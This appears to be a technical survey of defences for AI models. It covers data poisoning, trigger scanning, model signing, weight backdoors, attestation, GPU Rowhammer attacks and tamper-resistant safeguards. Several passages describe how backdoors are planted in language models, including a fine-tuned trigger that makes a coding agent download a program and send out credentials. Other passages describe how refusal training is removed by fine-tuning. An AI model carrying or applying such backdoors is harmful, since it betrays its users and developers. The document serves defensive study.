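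Poisoned documents don't have to look suspicious. The most effective ones in Hu and colleagues' study were ordinary prose, such as a technical note that mentioned the file path and the command together. They worked far better than imitation conversations with an agent, which a filter could recognise by their format. Developers also use filters to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, but then they know which subjects to look for.

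*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several filters on 5,040 honest maths examples mixed with 100 poisoned ones. Most found no poison. The best had an F1 score of 0.378 (a perfect filter scores 1), which means it caught roughly 38 of the 100 poisoned examples, since the researchers set the filters to flag about 2 percent of the data. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) also found that poison can survive such defences. In some of its tests, the defender knew exactly how the attack worked and what it targeted.

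Results are better for images with captions. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter that looks for patterns shared by a group of training examples, because poisoned examples have to push the model in the same direction. The filter suppressed a range of attacks in tests of 19 configurations and kept more clean data than some rival methods. The paper lists adaptive attacks as an important limit, along with false alarms on datasets that contain no poison.

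Some developers rewrite web pages with a language model before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims they had planted. A developer who rewrites every document also has to pay to run a model over the whole dataset.

A limit on how much text any one source can contribute forces the attacker to control more sources. With at most ten documents per domain, an attacker who wants to plant 250 has to use 25 domains. If each costs $10, the total is $250, still within the budget of RAND's weakest class of attacker. The limit has more effect on an attacker who buys expired domains, because each hosts thousands of images. It has very little effect on one who posts comments, because these are already spread over thousands of websites. For crowdsourced data, the developer can limit each contributor instead,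 but then has to stop people from opening several accounts.

Carlini and colleagues suggest a related rule, under which a developer accepts an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to poison many similar sites. But the rule would also exclude most of what makes a large dataset valuable, since much genuine material appears on only one site.

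### Searching a trained model for triggers

A developer can also look for backdoors after training. Models sometimes repeat passages from their training data, so they may also repeat the poisoned documents. A scanner called Trigger in the Haystack therefore lets a model generate text without a prompt and searches the output for possible triggers. The scan needs the weights but not the training data, so it could also help someone who suspects a backdoor was put directly into the finished weights.

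*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's central assumption on a model with a backdoor triggered by users who seem obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test covered only one backdoor, and the paper proposes a competing method. A fixed phrase repeated in hundreds of documents may be easier to find than a topic combined with a tone. But if the model never memorised the trigger, generating more texts won't help.

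A company that finds the trigger can't always block it. It could block a meaningless string of symbols, but not every file path that contains an ordinary name. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking what an agent is about to do, by running it in an isolated environment, allowing only approved commands or asking a person to confirm risky ones. These checks work whatever the trigger is, but asking for confirmation slows the agent down, and none of the checks detects a backdoor that only changes the model's advice.

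### Certified defence by partition

None of these defences guarantees that a given amount of poison will fail. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) does so for classifiers, models that choose from a fixed list of answers. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and lets the models vote. A poisoned example can affect only the model trained on the part that contains it.

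Suppose 50 models vote on whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, and cat wins by 31 votes to 19. Every vote the attacker changes from cat to dog reduces the lead by two.

| Models the attacker has changed | Votes for cat | Votes for dog |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 19 |
| 5 | 26 | 24 |
| 6 | 25 | 25 |
| 7 | 24 | 26 |

The answer stays the same with up to six changed models if ties go to cat, and up to five otherwise. In general, if the winner has a votes, the runner-up has b, and ties favour the winner, the answer stays the same with up to (a − b)/2 changed models, rounded down. The developer can compute this number for every answer without knowing anything about the attack.

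The number of poisoned examples the vote tolerates depends on how the developer divides the data. If the developer assigns examples by permanent record number, for instance, an altered example stays in its part, and the vote tolerates six alterations. The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) explains that the standard method assigns each example by a hash of its content. With this method, an altered example can move to another part, which affects two models. The same vote then tolerates six additions or deletions but only three alterations, or two if ties go against the winner.

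The guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger can't change the model's answer without poisoned data (*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, 2023). A sticker that covers most of the cat, for example, might fool even a model trained on clean data.

Levine and Feizi guaranteed the answers for at least half the test images against more than 500 added images on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs, the guarantee covered only nine added images. The method reduces accuracy because each of 50 models learns from a fiftieth of the data, and voting can't fully make up for this. Dividing the data into more parts limits the attacker further but makes every model weaker, which tends to produce closer votes. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*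 (2022) improves the guarantee by using each part to train several models. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) gets tighter guarantees by examining the models themselves, but only against attackers who change the labels.

The method is hard to apply to a large language model. If a developer divided 10 trillion tokens among 50 models, each would train on 200 billion, fewer than the 13-billion-weight model in the 250-document study was trained on. The developer would also have to run all 50 models for every answer. Voting is also difficult, because two models can give equally good answers in different words. The models can vote on one token at a time, but changing a single token may change the rest of the answer.

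The guarantee is also small compared with the known attacks. Even a unanimous vote of 50 models tolerates at most 25 changed models, so the guarantee does not cover 250 documents spread over all the parts. In practice the protection could be much better, because each part would contain only about five of those documents, and 100 were too few to poison any model in Souly and colleagues' study. If poisoning each model takes 250 documents, an attacker would have to plant 6,500 to control 26 of the 50 models, and know how to place them in the right parts.

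*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) provides some evidence that voting among models trained on separate data limits poisoning. The researchers fine-tuned 20 copies of a language model with one billion weights, each on a separate part of a set of human preferences that was 10 percent poisoned, and had the copies vote on every token. In the hardest case, the attack succeeded 47 percent of the time against a single model and 1.9 percent of the time against the group. The attack came from earlier work and wasn't designed to defeat voting. Only the fine-tuning data was divided, so a backdoor planted in the web text used for the original training would be present in all 20 copies and could win the vote.

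## Checking that weights are genuine and unaltered

An attacker who can edit or replace a finished model doesn't need to poison its training data. A model file passes through several machines, and often several organisations, before anyone uses the model. The table shows an open model's path from its publisher to a company's own GPU.

| Step | How someone could tamper | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher releases the model | Replace the files on the download page | The publisher signs the files before uploading them |
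| The company downloads it | Substitute another copy | Recompute the hashes and verify the signature |
| Someone compresses or fine-tunes it | Add a backdoor along with the change | Make the change in-house, or ask for evidence of what the editor did |
| A program loads the file | Hide executable code in it | Use a format that holds only numbers |
| The server starts | Run altered software | Hardware attestation |
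| The GPU runs the model | Flip bits in its memory | Error-correcting memory and checksums |

### Signing a model

A publisher can add a digital signature to each file using a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A hash posted on the download page reveals damage in transit, but an attacker who breaks into the page can replace the file and the hash together. The attacker can't sign the replacement file without the private key, which the publisher keeps somewhere else.

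*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard for signing whole models from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The signing program hashes every file, including the weights, settings and tokenizer, then lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The signature goes in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model.

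If an attacker changes even one weight, the hash of the weight file no longer matches the one in the signed manifest. If the attacker updates the manifest to match, its signature no longer verifies. An attacker can sign the new manifest with a different key, and that signature will be valid, so users have to know whose signature to expect. Publishers can sign with a company certificate, a bare key or Sigstore, a service that ties the signature to a login identity.

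*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced version 1.0 of the signing software in April 2025. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's model hub Kaggle has also integrated the standard. A signature helps only users who check it. NVIDIA's NIM software compares checksums automatically after a download, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes checking the signature as a separate procedure with its own tool.

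Signing a model involves hashing it, which takes little time. In *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), hashing a 15-gigabyte model took about 27 seconds. At that rate, one machine would take an hour to hash a 2-terabyte model, though several machines could share the work. Signing makes tampering much harder, because an attacker who wants to alter the model unnoticed must steal the private key or reach the model before the publisher signs it. A signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model is safe.

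### Files that can run code

Some model files can run malicious code on the computer that loads them, even if the weights themselves are harmless. Pickle, a common Python format for saving data, stores instructions for rebuilding objects, and those instructions can call other programs. The code in a malicious Pickle file therefore runs during loading, before anyone uses the model. It has the same access as the program that loaded the file, which on a shared research server may include other models' weights.

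Attackers have already hidden programs in model files, according to research by the security company F5 Labs quoted in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. F5 Labs warns against treating a model repository's own scans as a guarantee of safety. A more dependable measure is to refuse Pickle files and use a format such as safetensors, which holds only arrays of numbers and a description of them. The main drawback is having to convert older models, which should be done on an isolated machine because conversion requires opening the unsafe file.

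A safe format for the weights does not protect the files distributed with them. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* describes a backdoor in the chat template, a short script that arranges a conversation into the form the model expects. The popular GGUF format stores this script in the same file as the weights. An attacker who edits the script can change how the model answers every user without altering the weights. A hash of the weights alone would miss this change, but a signature over the whole file would detect it.

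### Backdoors in finished weights

In October 2026, the security company ProjectDiscovery showed how cheaply someone can plant a backdoor in an existing model. Its *How abliterated models can get you pwned* warns that any open model whose weights have been edited can carry a backdoor. The title mentions "abliterated" models, which are edited to remove their ability to refuse requests, because they are the most common reason people download modified weights without checking them.

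The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open Alibaba model that could already use software tools, on 500 ordinary examples and 125 altered ones. In each altered example, the user's message ended with a trigger phrase, and the answer was a command to download and run a program from an address the researchers controlled. They connected the model to Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. When the trigger appeared, the agent ran the program, which sent out the project's stored credentials. Since the model contains only the address, an attacker could change the program months later without altering the weights.

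Training took about two and a half hours on one rented GPU and cost about $8. All the experiments together cost under $50, well within the budget of RAND's weakest class of attacker. Getting victims to install the model is probably harder than training it.

The backdoor worked on all 50 test prompts with the trigger, and the model chose the right tool on all 50 without it. Altering 15 of 1,500 examples was enough to make a smaller version, with 1.5 billion weights, respond to the trigger 75 to 98 percent of the time. ProjectDiscovery concludes that "almost nothing you run today would notice" such a backdoor. Fifty prompts are limited evidence for that, because a model that went wrong on 6 percent of ordinary requests would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing them all. But a tester who doesn't know the trigger phrase is very unlikely to find it by chance. A rule that stops the agent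 from running downloaded programs could block this attack.

AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* also reports planting the same backdoor in five open models with one small fine-tune each. It discusses backdoors triggered by a concept instead of a fixed phrase, which leave no text to search for. Inspecting the weights is little help in finding a backdoor. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* presents BadSeek, a coding model with a slightly altered first layer, and notes that nobody can translate weights back into readable instructions as analysts do with ordinary malware.

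Comparing hashes with the original doesn't expose a backdoor of this kind when users want a modified model, because they expect the files to differ. Whoever modified the model can also sign the backdoored version, and the signature will be valid.

### BadEngram and built-in memory

Some recent models add a large table of learned values, which gives attackers another place to tamper. The model uses the last few tokens of the text to look up values in the table. A small set of weights, called the fusion weights, then processes each retrieved value. These weights include a gate that controls how strongly the value affects the model's calculation. DeepSeek calls its version of this memory Engram. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, released in August 2026, has a similar memory that contains 51 billion of the model's 176 billion weights.

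In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) put a backdoor in the Qwen model by changing only its fusion weights, leaving the table untouched. They changed 32.8 million weights, or 0.019 percent of the total. At 16 bits each, that is about 66 megabytes out of 352 gigabytes. They trained these weights so that a meaningless string of characters would make the model obey harmful requests. The accompanying table shows how often it did so on two standard sets of such requests, which the researchers had worded to get around refusals.

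| Model and prompt | HarmBench, 115 requests | AdvBench, 50 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no trigger | 1.7% | 0% |
| Original, with trigger | 3.5% | 0% |
| Backdoored, no trigger | 0.9% | 0% |
| Backdoored, with trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

The two columns come from separately trained versions. The AdvBench version also obeyed 45 percent of the HarmBench requests when the trigger was present, so the effect extended beyond its training examples. Without the trigger, it answered 84 of 100 simple factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original, a difference that could be due to chance.

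To test whether the backdoor worked through the memory, Fogel and colleagues built a small model with 14.2 million weights and a memory like Engram. The trigger produced the attacker's chosen output 96.6 percent of the time. When they forced the gates shut while the model read the trigger, the rate fell to 0.32 percent. They didn't repeat this test on Qwen, so the exact mechanism in the larger model is less certain.

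ProjectDiscovery's experiment shows that an attacker can plant a backdoor without such a memory. But when a model has one, a user could check only the main weights, find them unchanged, and miss a change to the memory. That mistake is easiest to make with Engram's design, which lets a developer store and distribute the memory table separately. Qwen's memory is in the same set of files as the rest of the model, so an ordinary signature covers it. Fogel and colleagues wrote a program that compares all these files with a signed manifest, and it accepted the original Qwen model and rejected the altered one. As they acknowledge, it can't detect a model that was already malicious when the publisher signed it.

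### Provenance before behaviour

In a joint paper on open models, which Help Net Security reported on in October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior". A company should confirm that it has the file the publisher released before testing how the model behaves. Tests can't replace this check, because a substituted model may pass all of them. If the model has no signature, the company should record its integrity as an open risk.

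The advice works best for a model that comes directly from a developer the company trusts. If someone else compressed or fine-tuned the model, a signature only identifies who made the changes. A company can avoid relying on that person by downloading the signed original and compressing or fine-tuning it itself. Chantasantitam and colleagues compressed an 8-billion-weight model in about 13 minutes, so compression is quick for small models. A long fine-tuning run is harder to repeat, and the company may lack the data.

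Behavioural tests are still necessary after the signature check, because the publisher may have made a mistake or may be malicious. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research towards a scanner for backdoors in open models. Such a scanner would be most useful when the company knows where a model came from but has no strong reason to trust its maker.

### Attesting how a model was made

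A developer may want to prove that a model scored well on a safety test without giving the model to the person who asks. Property attestation does this by tying a claim about a model to evidence signed by hardware. The system that Chantasantitam and colleagues built for large models uses Intel's TDX and an NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode. To prove a test result, it works as follows:

1. The person who wants the proof names the test and sends a number that nobody has used before.
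2. A confidential virtual machine loads the model and the test questions and hashes both.
3. It runs the test on the GPU and hashes the result.
4. It puts the name of the operation, the number and all the hashes in a report, together with the GPU's own attestation. Intel's certification software signs the report.
5. A regulator or customer checks the signature and the measurement of the virtual machine's software, then compares the hashes with trusted reference values.

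The same procedure can show which data a developer used for fine-tuning, or that a particular model produced a given answer. A customer could combine several such proofs to confirm that the model answering requests is the one that passed the test.

Training data may not fit in protected memory, so the virtual machine has to read records in random order from an ordinary disk, where someone who controls the host could alter them. The system hashes each record as it reads it and multiplies the hashes together. If three records have hashes of 2, 3 and 7, the product is 42 in any order. The real calculation uses far larger numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime, so the result is always the same size. Each hash also covers the record's position in the dataset, so the system can detect whether someone has swapped two records.

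Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead below 11 percent for common operations, but they divide the extra time by the total time, which includes the extra time. The last column here divides the extra time by the original time instead.

| Operation, with data read from disk where relevant | Without proof | With proof | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B | 258 minutes | 262 minutes | 1.4% |
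| Train GPT-2, 124 million weights | 401 minutes | 425 minutes | 6% |
| Test Llama 3.1 8B on the MMLU exam | 7.8 minutes | 8.8 minutes | 13% |
| Answer 50 prompts with Llama 3.1 8B | 227 seconds | 256 seconds | 13% |
| Prepare a small text dataset | 236 seconds | 379 seconds | 60% |
| Answer one prompt with Llama 3.1 8B | 15 seconds | 43 seconds | 198% |

The original times already include the slowdown from confidential computing. Proving a single answer is slow because the system hashes the whole model first, but a long conversation spreads the hashing time over many answers. Cryptographic proofs would not need trusted hardware, but Chantasantitam and colleagues cite a figure of about 15 minutes to verify a single training step of an older image model.

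The proofs depend on the hardware's signing keys, and the design doesn't defend against physical attacks. This is a serious gap because the developer making the claim may own the machine. Chuang and colleagues' cheap method of forging attestations could let a dishonest developer invent a training history. A regulator could reduce the risk by accepting proofs only from machines in an independent data centre. Even a genuine proof doesn't show that the training data wasn't poisoned. The largest training run tested was tiny by current standards, and proofs for training spread over many servers remain future work.

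### Flipped bits in GPU memory

Every check so far can succeed and the model can still change while it runs. Models often store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign, five for an exponent and ten for a fraction. The value is

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction/1024)

For 0.5, the exponent bits are 01110, or 14, and the fraction is zero, which gives 2^(14 − 15) = 0.5. If the first exponent bit flips to 1, the exponent becomes 11110, or 30, and the value becomes 2^(30 − 15) = 32,768. Most weights are smaller than 2, so this bit is normally 0. Flipping it to 1 in a single weight can make that weight large enough to overwhelm the rest of the model's calculation.

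An attacker can flip bits in a model's weights with Rowhammer, which reads certain rows of a memory chip so often that neighbouring cells lose their charge. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed this for the first time on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000 with GDDR6 memory. The attacker is an ordinary user who can run programs on a GPU shared with the victim. The attacker finds a weak memory cell, gets the victim's weights stored in it, then reads the neighbouring rows at least 12,300 times before the memory refreshes itself.

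The researchers tested five image classifiers, including ResNet50. For each type of flip, the table gives ResNet50's worst result in 50 attempts.

| Bit flipped from 0 to 1 | What 0.5 would become | Accuracy, originally 80.26% |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.5005 | 80.24% |
| Seventh-lowest fraction bit | 0.53 | 80.24% |
| Highest exponent bit | 32,768 | 0.02–0.08% |

The 50 attempts took about half an hour, but on average eight were enough to destroy almost all of a model's accuracy. Such a complete failure is easy to notice, so the attack is more useful for sabotage than for planting hidden behaviour, though earlier work on ordinary processors suggests that carefully chosen bit flips can also create backdoors. The attack caused only eight different bit flips on the A6000, with error correction switched off. It caused none on an RTX 3080 or on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a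 different type of memory.

Attacks published in 2026 are much stronger. GDDRHammer caused an average of 129 bit flips per memory bank, 64 times the earlier rate, according to TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control*. *GPUBreach* (2026) shows how an attacker can read and write anything in GPU memory by corrupting page tables, the GPU's records of where each program's memory is. That would let the attacker steal weights as well as alter them. An ordinary program can then exploit flaws in NVIDIA's driver to take over the whole computer, according to Saileshwar, quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUBreach Attack Enables Full CPU* (2026). heise online's *GPUBreach* reports that another attack, GeForge, also takes over the computer, but only if the owner has switched off the IOMMU, which restricts a GPU's access to main memory.

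These results mostly concern workstation cards. According to Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system*, one team tested 25 GPUs with GDDR6 memory and found most of them vulnerable, but could not break newer cards with GDDR6X or GDDR7. Frontier models usually run on data-centre GPUs with high-bandwidth memory. Lin and colleagues' failure on the A100 is more relevant to those GPUs, though they expect better attack patterns to be possible. Sims, in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, notes that nobody has reported a Rowhammer attack outside research.

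### What the memory defences let through

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra bits that let the hardware correct one flipped bit in each small block of data. Lin and colleagues found that ECC stops their attack. The other two defences in the table are a periodic checksum, which they mention but didn't measure, and storing weights as 8-bit whole numbers.

| Defence | Cost | Effect | What gets through |
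|---|---|---|---|
| ECC on an A6000 | 6.5% of memory; AI programs run 3–10% slower | Repairs single flips | Some combinations of flips in one block |
| Hashing a 15-gigabyte model every hour | About 0.75% of the time, at 27 seconds per hash | Reveals any change to the weights | Up to an hour of wrong answers |
| 8-bit whole-number weights | Some loss of accuracy, but half the memory | Limits the damage from each flip | Many small changes, or a flip in a scaling factor |

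For a year, NVIDIA recommended ECC as the answer to these attacks (Amir, 2026, *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*). *GPUThor* (2026) then described an attack that works on GPUs with ECC switched on. The attacker again needs only to run ordinary programs on a card such as the A4000 or A6000. The new method also cut the time to take over a computer from 21.9 hours to 1.1 minutes, according to a Korean news report (송, 2026, *엔비디아 워크스테이션 GPU, ECC 뚫려 루트 권한까지…GPUThor 공격 공개*). ECC is still worth its overhead because it blocks the simpler attack and repairs accidental errors, but it is no longer enough on a GPU that strangers can use.

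A checksum catches any number of bit flips, including combinations that ECC misses. The defender can check more often, which takes more computation, or use a faster checksum than the cryptographic hash in the table. An attacker who has taken over the computer could falsify the result, so a separate machine should compare it with the signed value. Checksums don't prevent the damage, and the server has to reload the model each time a check fails.

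The number format affects how much harm one flipped bit can do. Flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.5 produces 32,768 in the 16-bit format FP16, and about 1.7 × 10³⁸ in bfloat16, which is also 16-bit but has more exponent bits (eight). The error is much smaller in an 8-bit model that stores weights between −1 and 1 as whole numbers from −127 to 127. Such a model stores 0.5 as 64, and flipping the highest bit changes it to −64, or about −0.5, which is still a large error for one weight. These models also need scaling factors to convert the whole numbers back, and a flipped exponent bit in a scaling factor would affect every weight that uses it.

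Lin and colleagues' attack on another customer's model also requires the attacker and the victim to share a GPU. A company can prevent this version of the attack by giving each customer a whole GPU, as confidential computing requires, or by splitting the memory with NVIDIA's partitioning feature. Some of its hardware may then sit idle, which can cost more than ECC.

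## Making published or stolen weights hard to retrain for misuse

A signature lets users detect an altered model, but it doesn't stop someone who holds the weights from altering their own copy, often to remove its refusals. Developers usually teach a chatbot to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it after it has learned most of what it knows, which leaves that knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that likens such fine-tuning to a thin "wrapper" around the model's abilities. A short fine-tuning run on harmful examples can undo the refusal training.

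*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that access controls and filters on questions and answers don't work for open models, because users run the weights themselves. A thief can do the same, so a safeguard built into the weights is one of the few that still apply after a theft, provided the stolen version includes it.

The developer doesn't see when a safeguard against retraining fails, because the retraining happens on someone else's computer. The developer's best chance to find a weakness is to attack the model before release. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found no public sign that developers of open models were thoroughly testing what their models could do without safeguards.

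### Measuring the cost of restoring an ability

Researchers often report how many fine-tuning steps a safeguard withstands. A step is one update of the weights, but steps vary in size, so the number of tokens is a better measure:

tokens = steps × examples per step × tokens per example

The computing work is roughly proportional to the number of tokens times the number of weights. To judge a safeguard, one can compare the cost of restoring the ability with the cost of teaching it to a similar model that never had it:

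relative cost = cost of restoring the ability ÷ cost of teaching it from scratch

A value near 0 means the safeguard only hid the ability, while a value near 1 means the attacker gains almost nothing from the model's earlier ability.

An attack should count as a success only if the model remains useful. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) require that the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge exam, fall by no more than a tenth. When they dropped this condition, one attack made Qwen3-8B much more willing to answer harmful requests but cut its exam score from 59 to 18 percent.

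Many studies test for dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge related to weapons, not instructions for making them. Random guessing scores 25 percent, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the biology questions, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

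### Training against simulated tampering

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR that rehearses the attack during training. They first suppress the dangerous knowledge with an ordinary method, then run two nested loops. The inner loop fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would. The outer loop measures how much knowledge the attack recovered and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack recovers less. The outer loop repeats 750 times to minimise

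λ₁ × (average of L_TR(attack(θ)) over the simulated attacks) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, and attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. L_TR is low when the attacked model still lacks the dangerous knowledge, and L_retain is low when the unattacked model still handles ordinary text well. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims.

When Tamirisa and colleagues used L_TR to maximise the attacker's error, the model learned to disrupt the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then recovered quickly. They changed L_TR to reward the attacked model for being as uncertain as possible about the next token, and the defence lasted through the whole simulated attack.

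They then tried up to 26 fine-tuning attacks on an 8-billion-weight Llama model, most of them 500 steps long. The table compares average WMDP scores for TAR and RMU, an earlier method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

| Subject | No safeguard | RMU, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | Other knowledge, before and after adding TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
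| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

The averages make TAR look stronger than it is, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR was less reliable against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of added weights and takes less compute than retraining the whole model.

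Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, used the original code to repeat three of the original attacks on the biology version, running each five times with different random seeds. The best run of each attack scored above 60 percent, close to the score of the model without TAR. With slightly different training settings, the attack succeeded consistently.

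Qi and colleagues traced most of the remaining resistance to a burst of instability in the first few steps of retraining, much like the weakness that Tamirisa and colleagues had tried to remove. An attacker who gets past those steps can train almost normally. The version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined claimed resistance to 5,000 steps. A later version, which cites their work, claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

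TAR also damaged the model more than the first tests showed. The model's score on a set of school maths problems fell from 74 to 5 percent, and it often answered harmless biology questions with nonsense. In one test, it complied with 32 percent of harmful requests unrelated to weapons, up from 22 percent.

Qi and colleagues recommend narrower claims, like those for burglar-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A comparable claim for a model would specify which types of attack it withstands and for how many tokens.

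### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If a model never reads the dangerous material, fine-tuning has no hidden knowledge to uncover. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms associated with biological threats. About 92 percent of documents contain fewer than two and pass.
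2. A small language model reads the rest and estimates whether each one really contains dangerous material or is ordinary biology.

The second stage used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a stricter version that skips this stage and discards every document the first stage flags. That removed 8.4 percent of the main training data, including much harmless science. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities with either version. However, their models were weaker than other open models of the same size, and a stronger model might lose more from the filtering.

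The researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 documents about the missing subjects. The longest attacks ran for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, or two passes through the documents. The filtered models resisted throughout, whereas earlier safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's processing of dangerous topics.

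Filtering fails when the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and the filtered models answered them well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right document can also read it without a model. This limits the harm from simple look-up, but a model might still help a novice understand or apply the document.

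Filtering also works better against misuse that requires detailed scientific knowledge than against behaviors such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which don't depend on particular facts. Detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, so removing those documents takes out much of it. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic content, and found that they were not consistently harder to fine-tune for misuse than unfiltered ones.

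### Confining knowledge to removable weights

A filter has to label every document correctly, which is hard when a few dangerous paragraphs appear in a harmless article. *Gradient Routing* (2024) instead lets the developer choose which weights each kind of data can change. In one example network, the digits 0 to 4 train one half of a 32-unit layer, and the digits 5 to 9 train the other half. The developer can later delete either half.

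Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed this into selective gradient masking. They reserve a small part of every layer for the dangerous subject and treat the training documents in three ways:

- A document labelled dangerous changes only the reserved weights.
- A document labelled harmless passes through the model with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
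- A document with no clear label trains the model normally.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The method tolerates labelling mistakes. Unlabelled documents on the dangerous subject still mostly change the reserved weights, because those weights already handle that subject best. Shilov and colleagues measured this by removing Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish stories. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, but the finished model was only as good at Spanish as a model trained normally on about 1 million.

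They then trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. To test how well the removal lasted, they fine-tuned the model on equal amounts of biology and other text until it predicted biology articles as well as a model trained on all the data. The last column divides each result by the result for the strict filter, which also removed text on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The model trained with that filter is the closest to one that never learned biology.

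| How they removed biology | Steps to relearn it | Biology tokens | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 50 | 13 million | 0.14 |
| Filter for biology articles | 325 | 85 million | 0.92 |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million | 1 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million | 1 |

Biology made up 3.7 percent of the dataset's 3.7 billion tokens, or about 137 million tokens, so the attacker needed two-thirds as much biology text as the dataset contained. The attack required proportionally much less computation, because it used 184 million tokens including the other text, equal to 5 percent of the dataset's size.

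Masking made training 5 to 6 percent more expensive and left the model with more knowledge of medicine and chemistry than the strict filter did. The experiments used very small models and a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could carry out a task. Shilov and colleagues expect masking to fail, as filtering does, when the user supplies the information in the prompt.

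A developer also gets two models from one training run. It could give vetted biologists the full version and everyone else the reduced one, so a thief who reached the ordinary servers would get only the reduced model. The drawback is that the reserved weights are so few that they could be stolen quickly, and the developer would have to guard them much more tightly than their size suggests. Shilov and colleagues reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units in each layer. If the reserved part were 2 percent of a 3.6-terabyte model, it would fill 72 gigabytes. In Brown and colleagues' text-only scenario, a thief who already had the reduced version could smuggle out the missing part in 120 days, compared with 6,000 for the full model.

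### How the safeguards fared in 2026

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to compare safeguards under the same conditions. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models, five of which had extra safeguards, with 40 settings for each combination. They scored the results with StrongREJECT, which rates answers to harmful requests from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (a full and convincing answer). Every model reached at least 0.74 under some attack while keeping its general abilities. Larger models were no harder to break. Fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples brought a 70-billion-weight Llama model to 0.93.

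TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 but cut the model's exam score from about 45 to 18 percent before any attack. Hossain and colleagues also tuned two safeguards against a weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2 percent harmful data. Booster, the first in the table below, trains a model to react less to harmful examples.

| Model and safeguard | Weak attack, no safeguard | Weak attack, with safeguard | Full attack, with safeguard |
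|---|---|---|---|
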